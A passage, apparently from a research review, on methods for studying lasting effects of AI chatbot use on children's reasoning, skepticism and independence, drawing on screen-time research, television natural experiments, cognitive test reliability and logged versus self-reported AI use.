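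Rohrer and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the analyses in a multiverse often answer different questions. Monitoring the Future has eleven measures of technology use, including social media, phone calls, and using a computer for schoolwork. Researchers can take the median result across these measures, but it is hard to say what that median estimates. Rohrer and colleagues also describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume the most common result is the most likely one. A result can be common because a survey has many questions of one kind, which lets researchers build many specifications from them.

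Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, try to fix this by sorting choices into those that are interchangeable, those that are not, and those where the researcher is unsure. Rohrer and colleagues reply that researchers will often be unsure in practice, and that without a registered plan they could call whichever choices suit the result interchangeable.

A specification curve cannot correct a flaw that all its specifications share. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show how models that ignore confounding factors lead to biased conclusions. I think Orben and Przybylski's result should be read with this in mind, because if no survey question captures why some children turn to a screen, all 20,004 of their regressions will be wrong in the same way.

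Screen-time research established that the association between technology use and children's outcomes in its surveys is weak, but it did not establish how much a particular use helps or harms a particular child.

### When television arrived

Economists avoided part of this problem by looking for places where something other than the family's choice determined what children could watch.

*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) used the uneven arrival of television in American cities to estimate how early viewing affected later test scores. Most cities got their first station between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s, but a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952 made some wait years longer, for reasons that had little to do with their children. The scores came from the Coleman study, a large national survey of schools in 1965. An extra year of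 television before school age raised adolescents' average scores by an estimated 0.02 SD, and the researchers could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD per year.

By 1965 nearly all of these adolescents had lived with television for years, so the study compares children who had it early with children who had it a little later, and tests them about a decade after the difference in exposure ended. This comes very close to measuring a lasting effect in the strict sense, which few studies of any technology have done.

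Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, studied *Sesame Street*, the educational programme for preschoolers that began in 1969. Some areas received it on VHF channels and others on UHF, which had a weaker signal that many sets of the time picked up badly or not at all. In areas with good and bad reception, Kearney and Levine compared children who were young enough to benefit when the programme began with older children from the same places. They used census records to check whether each child was in the right school grade for their age. Good reception reduced the likelihood of having fallen behind by about 14 percent. The gains were largest for boys, for Black children and in disadvantaged areas. The evidence on how far these children went in school, and on their later work, was inconclusive, so the early advantage may have faded.

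Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, studied the spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities, which got it at different times, mostly for reasons of supply. Cable brought commercial channels to children who had grown up with public broadcasting. Boys with more years of exposure scored lower on the ability tests that Norway gives to military conscripts, and fewer of them finished high school. There was no effect on girls' high school completion. The losses appeared to come from light entertainment, and the point estimates were worst for boys from more educated families.

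### Why the three results differ

The first explanation is that the programs differed in content. *Sesame Street* was produced to teach letters and numbers, while Norway's new channels showed entertainment and sold advertising around it. American television in the early 1950s offered mixed programming, and its average effect was close to zero.

The second is displacement, or what the child would otherwise have done with the time. In the American data, an extra year of television helped most where English was not the main language at home and where the mother had not finished high school. Television probably gave some of those children more English than they would otherwise have heard. It was a loss for the Norwegian boys with educated parents, who may have given up reading, or conversation with their parents, to watch game shows.

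This account fits the evidence well, but it is inferred from which groups gained and which lost, since census records and conscription tests don't record what a child gave up. Age could also explain part of the contrast, because the American studies concern preschoolers and the Norwegian one covers exposure through childhood.

*Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 38 studies of young children in which more screen use went with weaker language skills (a correlation of −0.14). Researchers often attribute this to lost conversation with parents. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the correlation, because parents who talk less to their children may also use screens more.

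### The evidence in 2026

Two reviews from this year take in most of the stronger recent studies, and both leave out surveys taken at a single moment.

Vlachos, Cortesi and Cabeza Martinez (2026) reviewed 81 longitudinal and experimental studies of academic performance for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Unregulated and recreational use, especially passive social media use and switching between media while working, was associated with lower performance, while purposeful use of educational content could improve it. The experiments directly support two of the mechanisms that could explain lower performance, that devices interrupt attention and that they take time from the task. The reviewers also say that inconsistent methods make the studies hard to compare.

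Teague, Somoray, Shatte and colleagues (2026) pooled 153 longitudinal studies that followed about 360,000 children and teenagers for an average of about two and a half years, according to the PsyPost news article *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health* (Dolan, 2026). Social media use predicted more depression and behavioural problems and lower academic achievement. Video games were linked to more aggression, but also to slightly better attention and executive functioning, the mental skills that include working memory and self-control. The associations were small to moderate, roughly the size of those for a poor diet or too little exercise.

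Teague told PsyPost that the study can't prove causation, because struggling children may use social media differently and a difficult home could cause both the use and the distress. She also said the original studies controlled for such factors inconsistently. Pooling 153 studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

There are also fewer studies of thinking and schooling than the totals suggest. Banerjee and Holly, in *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* (2026), found 267 longitudinal studies published between 2014 and 2024. These focused mainly on mental health, and Banerjee and Holly list educational outcomes among the gaps. Most of what researchers know about long-term screen effects therefore concerns mental health, so a study of reasoning can borrow methods from this research but can't use its findings to predict effects on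 reasoning.

### What to do differently with AI

AI researchers have made little use of this history. Žnidarič and colleagues mapped which papers cite which, and found the AI papers almost entirely disconnected from the research on smartphones, multitasking and social media. The AI studies also relied overwhelmingly on participants' own reports.

Total time is a poor measure of exposure, and it may be worse for AI than for television. One child can copy an essay from a chatbot in five minutes, while another spends an hour being quizzed by it on the causes of the First World War. Measured in minutes, the second child is the heavier user. If outsourcing harms learning and quizzing helps it, a study of hours of use could find that AI is good for children mainly because the harmful use takes less time. Self-reports are also a problem. Orben notes in *Discussion*, the closing chapter of her thesis,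 that different measures of teenagers' technology use did not correlate strongly, which is one reason to collect logs as well as questionnaires.

Television displaced other activities by taking up time, whereas a chatbot can displace the practice within an activity that the child still appears to be doing. Researchers therefore need to record which steps of the task the child still did and how she used any time she saved.

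The reanalyses give researchers a good reason to fix their analysis before seeing the results. Suppose a team has four measures of AI use, five tests of reasoning, three age groups, two sets of controls and two ways of handling missing answers. That makes 240 possible analyses. Even if AI has no effect, about 12 of them will come out significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and an honest team that tries a few analyses and reports the clearest result could publish one of these false positives.

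Registering a plan in advance prevents this only if the team has not already seen the data. Orben points out that researchers using public datasets cannot prove they haven't, so registration could not fix most research on existing surveys. Researchers studying AI use are in a better position, because most of the relevant data do not exist yet. Before a cohort's next wave of testing, a team can register its plan, including which uses of AI count as exposure and which variables it will control for. Those variables should be measured before the child starts using AI, to avoid the dispute over attitudes to school. The plan should keep test scores as a continuous scale, or justify any cut-off, and should allow for a curved relationship between AI use and scores.

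Where the data already exist, the team can explore one survey freely, test what it finds on another, and report which results came from which survey. Specification curves are still useful as a check on the registered analysis. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that a researcher might choose a sensible main analysis and put the multiverse in the supplement, which keeps the question fixed and shows readers how much the answer depends on the analytic choices.

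## How can reasoning, skepticism and independence be measured in children?

A team that registers its plan in advance has to name the tests it will use. Good tests exist for some kinds of reasoning, and developmental psychologists have a good method for studying skepticism in young children. But most research on dependence on AI relies on questionnaires answered by university students.

### Reasoning

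The NIH Toolbox, which the Brookings commentary suggested using like a growth chart, is a set of short iPad tests. The brochure for Version 3 (NIH Toolbox, 2023) lists tests of attention, mental flexibility and reasoning that start at age 4 and take three to seven minutes each. In the Flanker test, a child must focus on one item in a row and ignore its neighbours. In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, the child sorts pictures by one feature, such as colour, then switches to another, such as shape. Reasoning draws on both abilities, but a child could do well on both tests and still not notice that an argument has no evidence behind it.

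The Visual Reasoning Test, new in Version 3, comes closer, because the child has to work out a rule and apply it. The Toolbox's Fluid Composite leaves this test out, so researchers who want the score have to ask for it specifically. The composite combines five tests of attention, flexibility, memory and speed, although its name suggests problem solving in unfamiliar situations.

*Development and validation of the visual reasoning test for the NIH Toolbox* (2026) compares the new test with the best-known older one, the matrix test in the Wechsler intelligence scales. A matrix test shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the child picks the piece that completes the pattern. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.45 to 0.55, only moderate agreement for tests of the same ability, so a study that switched from one to the other halfway through could not treat the scores as interchangeable.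 According to *The Structure of Cognitive Abilities and Associations with Problem Behaviors*, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study gave children the Wechsler matrix test at ages 9 to 11, so a follow-up of them should probably use it again.

Few children practise abstract-shape puzzles at school, so scores on matrix tests do not depend much on the syllabus. But a child who has had a chatbot write her essays for three years has missed practice at building arguments in words, and a seven-minute test with shapes may not detect the loss. If heavy AI users did as well as other children on matrix tests, that would be reassuring about only one kind of reasoning.

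Argument-evaluation tests measure verbal reasoning. The child reads a short argument, such as "My cousin's grades fell after he got a phone, so phones make people fail", and decides whether the reason supports the conclusion. People of all ages tend to rate an argument highly when they like its conclusion, so a good test includes weak arguments for conclusions that children already believe and sound arguments for conclusions they find unlikely. An 8-year-old who reads slowly may miss a flaw because she has lost track of the argument, so the examiner should read the arguments aloud to younger children.

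A transfer task presents a problem unlike any the child has practised. Children who have learned in science lessons to compare plants grown with and without fertilizer might have to judge a claim that new shoes made the school's runners faster. A child who asks whether runners without the new shoes also got faster has applied the idea of a comparison group in a new setting. If AI affects general ability and not just knowledge of the current topic, the effect should show in transfer tasks. But each task takes a long time and needs a human marker, so a child may do only two or three, and luck then plays a large part in her score. A task also stops being unfamiliar once it has appeared in a few classrooms.

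The Toolbox's reliability depends heavily on the interval between tests. When 190 people took the Visual Reasoning Test twice within two weeks, its reliability was 0.77, on a scale where 1 means everyone got the same score both times. Reliability can be much lower over a year. Taylor, Frenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the NIH toolbox cognitive battery in children and adolescents*, gave the earlier version of the Toolbox to healthy 9- to 15-year-olds once a year for three years. Reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.76. Depending on the test and the interval, between 15 and 78 percent of the children moved up or down by at least one standard deviation.

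A fall of one standard deviation (SD) takes a child from the 50th percentile to the 16th, yet falls that large were common among healthy children in Taylor and colleagues' study. The Toolbox they used therefore can't track an individual child's thinking the way a height chart tracks growth. Researchers can still use it to compare large groups, because group averages stayed fairly steady from year to year, but noisy scores make effects look smaller. If a test's reliability is 0.5, a true loss of 0.20 SD shows up as about 0.14 SD.

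Some of the movement may be real, since children develop at different speeds. The earlier version had looked reliable when researchers retested children within three weeks, which suggests that a year brings changes a short retest misses. *Development and Validation of the NIH Toolbox Version 3.0 for Children* reports moderate to strong retest reliability in a study that recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,248 Americans aged 3 to 17. The yearly retest would be worth repeating with Version 3 before a long study relies on it. For children under 7, the Toolbox gives only one overall composite, without separate scores for fluid ability and acquired knowledge.

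Researchers also need to know how much children normally improve. *Convergent and divergent brain–cognition development in early adolescence* reports the gains of 2,949 ABCD participants between about ages 10 and 12. They improved by 0.53 SD in vocabulary and 1.07 SD in processing speed, but did not improve on a test of remembering word lists. If outsourcing slowed a child's vocabulary growth by a fifth for those two years, she would be only about 0.1 SD behind.

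Researchers have to use raw or uncorrected scores to see such growth, because an age-corrected score stays the same for a child who improves at the same rate as her peers. *Associations of Low‐Level Prenatal Alcohol and Cannabis Exposure With Adolescent Cognitive Trajectories* uses uncorrected scores to study change for this reason.

### Skepticism

The standard method for children of about 3 and up is the selective-trust task. The child first watches two informants name familiar things, one correctly and the other incorrectly, such as by calling a ball a shoe. The experimenter then shows the child an unfamiliar object, each informant gives it a different made-up name, and the child says which name is right. A child who sides with the previously accurate informant is using a track record to decide whom to believe.

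Researchers have adapted the task to machines by making one informant a robot. In the experiment behind The New Daily's *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023), preschoolers preferred to learn from an accurate robot rather than an inaccurate human. That pairing alone cannot distinguish a child who likes robots from one who notices errors. *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024) varied the reliability of both informants. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that children aged 3 to 6 tended to trust the robot over the human when the two gave conflicting information. Older children seem to give more weight to an informant's past accuracy and less to whether it is human.

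Less trust is not always better judgment. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues) reports the difference in its title and also notes that children forgive people's occasional mistakes. Whether the children or the adults judged better depends on how often the robot was wrong. This matters for chatbots, which are right most of the time. An informant who calls a ball a shoe is easy to dismiss, so a useful AI version of the task would include a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten and makes its mistakes in a subject where a careful child could learn to expect them.

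A test of justified doubt has to include both true and false claims, because a child who doubts everything will also reject the false ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a class ten true statements and ten false ones. Anna accepts nine of the true statements and three of the false ones, while Ben accepts three of the true statements and one of the false ones. Anna is better at telling them apart. If the score is the percentage of true statements accepted minus the percentage of false statements accepted, she scores 60 points and Ben scores 20. A child who doubted everything would score zero. On the false statements alone, Ben would do better, because he rejected nine and Anna rejected seven. A media-literacy course could therefore make children like Anna respond more like Ben, and their results would improve on a test made up only of fake news.

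Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026), in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, developed a questionnaire to measure children's trust in AI, starting with a sample of 289. They found that the answers reduced to a single dimension of general trust, and concluded that scales made for adults suit children poorly. A single trust score can show that 12-year-olds trust AI less than they did two years ago, but not whether they have become better at catching its errors.

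Watching what children do is a better way to measure skepticism than asking them how skeptical they are. Scientific American describes an experiment by the psychologist Evan Orticio in which children first heard varying numbers of false claims about animals. They then heard a claim about "zorpies", aliens in sunglasses, and could tap on any of 20 zorpies to remove the glasses and count the eyes before deciding whether the claim was true. The number of taps measured skepticism, and children who had heard more false claims checked more zorpies. A study of AI could similarly let children check a chatbot's claim against a book before they accept it. It should also include a chatbot that has always been right, since checking everything that chatbot states wastes time.

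Teenagers need harder material. In a source-checking task, the student opens a real or realistic web page about, for example, the effects of a sugar tax, and judges whether it is trustworthy. The researcher records whether the student leaves the page to find out who runs it or judges it by how professional it looks. Half the pages should be trustworthy, for the reason Ben's score illustrates. Tasks like this also need regular updating. For example, clumsy writing used to be a fair sign of a bad source, but bad sources can now use AI to write fluently.

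### A parent or a chatbot

Psychologists at Uppsala University in Sweden tested whether children prefer to ask ChatGPT or their own parent. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published the study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. The study included 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child talked with ChatGPT's voice mode for about five minutes and then got 21 questions. For each question, the child chose to ask either the AI on an iPad or a parent, who was waiting in another room with a phone. Only the chosen source answered.

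Seven questions were factual, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word. Seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without speaking. For each set, the score runs from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI).

| Type of question | Age 6 | Age 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 2.83 |
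| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.74 means that the average child asked the AI roughly five of the seven questions. The researchers had predicted the results for questions about facts and about the child's own life, but made no prediction for questions about other people. Children preferred the AI slightly more for these than for questions about facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

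Overall, 82 percent of the children agreed that the AI could make mistakes, including 94 percent of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought her parent knew more than the AI, while the six-year-olds were evenly divided.

These results do not show whether the children lacked skepticism, because neither informant had a record of being right or wrong, and preferring ChatGPT to a parent on the distance to the moon is sensible. The results for questions about other people are more interesting, because such questions often have no single right answer and a parent knows the child's classmates. The choices show whom children would ask, not whether they would believe the answer. The researchers did not ask the children for their reasons, and they acknowledge that the novelty of the AI and the extra time children spent getting used to it may have affected the choices. The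 sample also came from a single Swedish university city. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children’s trust in Google’s ability to answer questions*, also varied the type of question, asking 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would better answer questions about the past, present and future. For a study of AI's effects, the main lesson from both designs is that trust depends on the subject, so an average over all subjects hides these differences.

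### Independence

Psychologists have mostly studied dependence on AI by asking people about it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, and more than half used college or university students, although the largest sample was 3,843 adolescents.

The questionnaires cover at least three things. Some ask about compulsive use, such as finding it hard to stop, some about emotional attachment, and some about relying on AI for thinking, which is the kind of dependence that matters most here. Dagnino and colleagues found that several scales combine these in a single score. One scale, for example, asks people whether they use ChatGPT involuntarily, whether it is like an intimate friend, and whether they always prefer it for finding information. A teenager who uses ChatGPT because they are lonely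 could therefore get the same score as one who uses it because it is efficient.

Labels can also mislead. One scale has a part called "functional dependence" that mostly measures trust in what the AI writes. Many scales borrow their questions from research on gaming, social media and smartphone addiction, and one study adapted items from a scale for addiction to fast food. Researchers who borrow these questions assume that relying on AI works like an addiction, but a child can have AI write every essay without feeling any craving, so questions about craving would miss her reliance. Self-report also has a particular weakness in children, because a child who has always worked with AI may not know what she could do alone.

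Behaviour gives more direct evidence of independence. One simple measure is how long a child works on a problem before asking for help, and whether she writes anything down first. A long wait isn't always a sign of independence, because some children are stuck but too shy to ask. The problems should include some the child can solve alone and some she can't. An independent child tries the first kind herself and asks for help with the second kind once she sees that she is stuck.

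Persistence after help is removed is harder to fake. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that measured it in American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave all participants three more problems to do alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on results, so a participant who pressed "skip" had decided not to try.

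On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and participants with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

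The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar, with solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something. Among the 585 participants who remained after exclusions, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, and the gap shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. The AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, with reading comprehension questions and 168 participants, the AI group again scored lower (76 against 89 percent) and skipped more (8 against 1 percent).

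The evidence is therefore stronger for worse unassisted performance than for reduced persistence. The two measures also overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In each experiment, the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in problems solved.

Liu and colleagues also compared participants by how they had used the AI in the second experiment. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who chose not to use it at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which had no AI either. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly.

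The participants were adults who spent about 10 to 15 minutes on the task and took the test immediately, so the experiments do not show what happens to children or whether the effect lasts until the next day. A long study could use the same method. A child who has used chatbots for years could work alone on a hard puzzle while a researcher records how many attempts she makes before giving up. The puzzle should be one she has reason to care about, because giving up on a dull one with nothing at stake may be a reasonable choice.

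Willingness to disagree with AI is another behavioural measure. The child answers a question, sees a chatbot's suggestion, and then gives a final answer. The researcher makes some suggestions right and others wrong, and counts how often the child changes a right answer to a wrong one and a wrong one to a right one. Both counts matter because always rejecting the chatbot's suggestions is as poor a result as always accepting them.

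In a theoretical paper, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) explains why counting requests for help is a poor substitute for these tasks. Ru distinguishes who carries out a step from who decides the goal, the standard and the final judgment. A student might ask a chatbot ten times for dates and quotations but build the argument herself, while another who asks only once, for what to argue, may have let the chatbot do the thinking even if he writes every sentence without help.

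### Comparing scores over years

A child's scores at 11 and 17 are comparable only if the test measures the same thing both times. A test has this property, called measurement invariance, when people with the same ability have the same expected score, regardless of when they are tested or which group they belong to. *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study* gives an example from a short delinquency questionnaire. Black adolescents were more likely to report an arrest than white adolescents with similar levels of delinquency, so the arrest question exaggerated the difference in behaviour between the two groups.

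To check for this, researchers estimate how difficult each question is and how strongly it reflects the underlying ability, then compare these estimates across years and groups. If one question has drifted, they can drop it and use the others to link scores across years. AI use could make scores misleadingly high or low. For example, heavy users may know certain words because chatbots overuse them, and so score higher on a vocabulary test than their general vocabulary warrants. But the check only compares questions with one another, so it can't detect drift that affects every question at once.

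Version 2 of the Toolbox will go off sale after June 2027 and lose official support after August 2028, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, an American rehabilitation hospital that keeps a database of such tests. A cohort that started with Version 2 will have to switch to Version 3. To connect the old scores with the new ones, researchers can give both versions to some of the children in the same year. The Version 3 norms, published in 2023, are also valuable because most of the children tested for them had probably had little or no contact with chatbots, and nobody will be able to collect such norms again.

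Children also get better at a test by taking it. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* explains that the study's designers looked for tests with small practice effects. If AI users and other children take the same tests equally often, practice should raise both groups' scores by about the same amount without changing the difference between them. Practice is a bigger problem when researchers look only at one group's change over time, because it can hide a slowdown. A large bank of questions, such as the Visual Reasoning Test's 180, helps because children need not see the same ones twice.

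If heavy AI users are also the most likely to secretly use AI during a remote test, the test will overstate their ability and hide any harm. Liu and colleagues only asked participants to do the final problems without AI, and some may have ignored the request. *A pilot study of remote cognitive assessment in children* describes a more careful arrangement, in which an examiner watches the child by video throughout and controls the test from another iPad. That should catch most cheating, although a child could still use a phone outside the camera's view. Testing at school with phones in another room is safer, and a long study should avoid switching arrangements partway through.

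Finally, skills may lose or gain value over time. Few people now mind that children are slower at long division than their grandparents were, and by 2035 drafting a formal letter unaided may seem just as unimportant. Liu and colleagues argue that some skills a machine can perform still matter because others depend on them, as algebra depends on fractions. Researchers can't know in advance which skills will matter, but they can report each one separately instead of combining them into one score, so that readers in 2035 can decide which losses are important. From the first year of the study, they can also include new tasks, such as finding the errors in an AI's draft, alongside the old ones.

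### Testing the same child with and without AI

A paired design gives each child two versions of the same task, one with AI and one without. The Chinese homework and exam scores resemble such a pair, but they come from different tasks done under different conditions.

Suppose a study compares 14-year-olds who have used chatbots freely for written homework for three years with similar students who have not. In one version of the task, students read two sources that disagree about whether school should start later, then write and defend a recommendation. A second version is equally difficult but uses a different topic. Each student does one version with a chatbot and the other without, and researchers randomize which version and which condition come first. The two sessions are two weeks apart because Liu and colleagues found that people do worse alone immediately after using AI. Markers score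 the essays out of 100 without knowing which were written with AI help.

The table shows invented average scores for the comparison students and five possible results for the AI users.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison students | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| AI users: hidden loss | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| AI users: better use of AI | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| AI users: shift | 50 | 85 | 35 |
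| AI users: double loss | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| AI users: general benefit | 70 | 85 | 15 |

In the hidden-loss pattern, the AI users' essays are fine when they have the chatbot, and only the unassisted test shows that they write and argue less well on their own. In the next row, three years of use have taught them to work well with AI without weakening their ability to work alone. The shift hypothesis predicts the shift pattern, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the students will need as adults.

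The most worrying result would be a double loss, in which students do worse both with and without the chatbot. Students who can't judge an argument alone may also fail to notice when the chatbot's argument is bad. Supporters of AI tutoring hope for a general benefit, in which students learn something they can use anywhere.

The gain from AI can't be interpreted by itself. A gain of 25 points can occur with either a serious loss or no loss, and a gain of 15 occurs with the best result in the table, the worst result, and the students who hardly used AI. Companies and schools that report only how much better students do with a tool are in effect reporting only the last column.

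The difference between two scores is also less reliable than either score. If each has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Researchers should therefore compare the groups' averages in each column rather than pick out individual children who depend on AI.

When students use a chatbot on a test task, the task has to require some work from them. If the chatbot can write an 85-point essay from one request, every student who copies it gets 85, and the score measures the chatbot's ability, not the student's. Researchers can prevent this by making the task depend on facts that only the student has, such as the results of a survey in her own class, or by setting up the chatbot to make a few mistakes that the student can catch by checking.

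Studies that last several years also have to deal with chatbots improving. Students tested with AI at 14 and again at 17 would do better the second time even if they had learned nothing. Using the same model in every wave of testing solves that, but by the last wave the students will be using a tool several years older than the one they have at home. Changes in chatbots don't create this problem for scores on tests taken without AI, so those scores are the better main outcome for a long study.

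## How can a child's AI use be measured?

Researchers studying lasting effects also have to establish which children used AI, when, and for what. They can ask the children, record activity on their devices, or read their conversations with AI. These methods can produce very different results for the same child.

### What children report and what devices record

Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed data from Aura, a commercial app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. The data cover 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025, of whom 31.9 percent used a generative AI app. The share rose with age, from 9 percent at ages 8 and 9 to 42 percent at 13 and 14 and 50 percent at 15 to 17.

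These users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on it, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, because a few heavy users pulled up the mean. According to the abstract, the heaviest users spent over 40 minutes a day, but in the results that figure describes weekend days. One child averaged almost three hours.

The true figures are almost certainly higher. Aura measured use mainly from typing inside apps, so it missed children who spoke to a chatbot or opened one in a web browser, as well as AI built into search engines and other apps. A parent's monitoring app is also unlikely to be running on a school laptop. Maheux and colleagues suggest that browser use may involve more homework help and app use more companionship. If so, their log leaves out much of the use that matters most for reasoning. Typing time also excludes reading, so if a child pastes in a question and spends ten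 minutes copying out the reply, the log may record only a few seconds of use.

In a nationally representative poll that Maheux and colleagues cite, 51 percent of 13- to 18-year-olds reported using chatbots, close to the logged share. The poll may undercount use too, because the log misses chatbot use in browsers and should therefore come out well below an accurate survey.

Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, found that 36 percent of American respondents aged 13 to 17 used a chatbot daily. This figure is not comparable with the logged shares because they surveyed only teenagers who had already tried a chatbot, about a year after Aura's data begin. It also doesn't contradict the tiny median, since a child who types one ten-second question every day would count as a daily user in a survey but log only 0.17 minutes a day.

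Researchers have compared self-reports with logs much more thoroughly for older media than for AI. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson et al., 2021) pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of only 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. The average self-report fell within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons, and the rest were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Only two of the correlations came from adolescents.

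*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared logged phone use with self-reports from 495 ABCD participants aged about 14. Logged use correlated at 0.45 with the teenagers' reports for the same three weeks, but at 0.18 with their reports for the past year. Memory over long periods is therefore a weak source of data, and the Chinese homework study relies on it for the date when each student started using AI.

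Logs can also be wrong, for example by missing activity on other devices. The same teenagers reported 3.4 hours of gaming a day for the past year and their phones recorded half an hour, but they said only a third of their gaming was on a phone. The logs also covered only Android users, because Apple blocked such logging apps at the time, although 1,483 participants had agreed to install one.

### Reasons to hide AI use

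People forget how long they spent on social media, and with AI they may also be embarrassed to report their use. In a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates by Ling, Kale and Imas, 60 percent said they used AI tools, but 90 percent thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. In a follow-up survey, students mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

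*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment to measure AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates. Half the students see a list of harmless activities and report how many they have done, without saying which. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive activity, in this case cheating with AI. If the second group's average count is 0.25 higher, about 25 percent have cheated with AI. The study found almost three times as much AI cheating this way as by asking directly. The method works because nobody learns which students cheated, but this also means researchers can't use it to identify which children have been exposed to AI. They can only use it to estimate how much an ordinary questionnaire undercounts.

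Contractor and Reyes compared students' answers with their ChatGPT logs. The logs showed that 29 percent of the students with AI access drafted text with it and 23 percent edited with it, but a week later only 17 and 14 percent reported doing so. Students also under-reported asking for explanations, which few people would be ashamed of. The logs showed 56 percent doing this and 46 percent reported it, so some of the gap is probably forgetting. But proportionally, students under-reported drafting about twice as much as asking for explanations, and drafting is the use most likely to replace practice.

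### Why minutes are the wrong unit

Counting total minutes can make a child who copies AI-written essays look like a lighter user than one who spends an hour being quizzed by AI. This problem may get worse as models get faster and need fewer corrections, because a child could hand over more of her homework each year while spending less time with AI.

*Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) describes 112 secondary students who worked on mathematics with an AI tutor. Changes in the kind of help they asked for predicted their scores on a later test without AI, but the length of the interaction did not. The study is small, and only 95 students took both tests, but it supports measuring AI use by the kinds of help students request instead of the minutes they spend.

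Time spent on homework may be more informative than time spent with a chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

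This measure needs no questionnaire or access to private conversations. However, it describes a group and cannot identify which students used AI, because one child may finish quickly by pasting and another because she is good at word problems.

### Classifying what the AI did

A more useful record shows what the AI did for each request and whether the child had tried first. This distinction draws on older research on how students seek help, which distinguishes executive help-seeking, meant to get the task done, from instrumental help-seeking, meant to get just enough help to continue. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) applies the same terms to chatbot use.

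| What the AI does | The child tried first | The child did not try first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the answer | She has solved an equation, doubts her result and asks for the solution | She pastes in the worksheet and copies the results |
| Gives a hint or explanation | She is stuck on the third step and asks what to do next | She asks how to begin before reading the question properly |
| Checks work | She asks whether her paragraph supports its claim | She asks for corrections to an essay that a chatbot wrote |
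| Converses | She defends an argument from her own essay against objections | She chats about a film |

Researchers should count requests per assignment as well as the share of each type. A child who makes only two requests a year, both for answers, has a 100 percent share of answer requests but almost no exposure. The hypothesis that outsourcing harms development mostly concerns the top right cell, so researchers could preregister the number of requests in that cell as their main measure of exposure.

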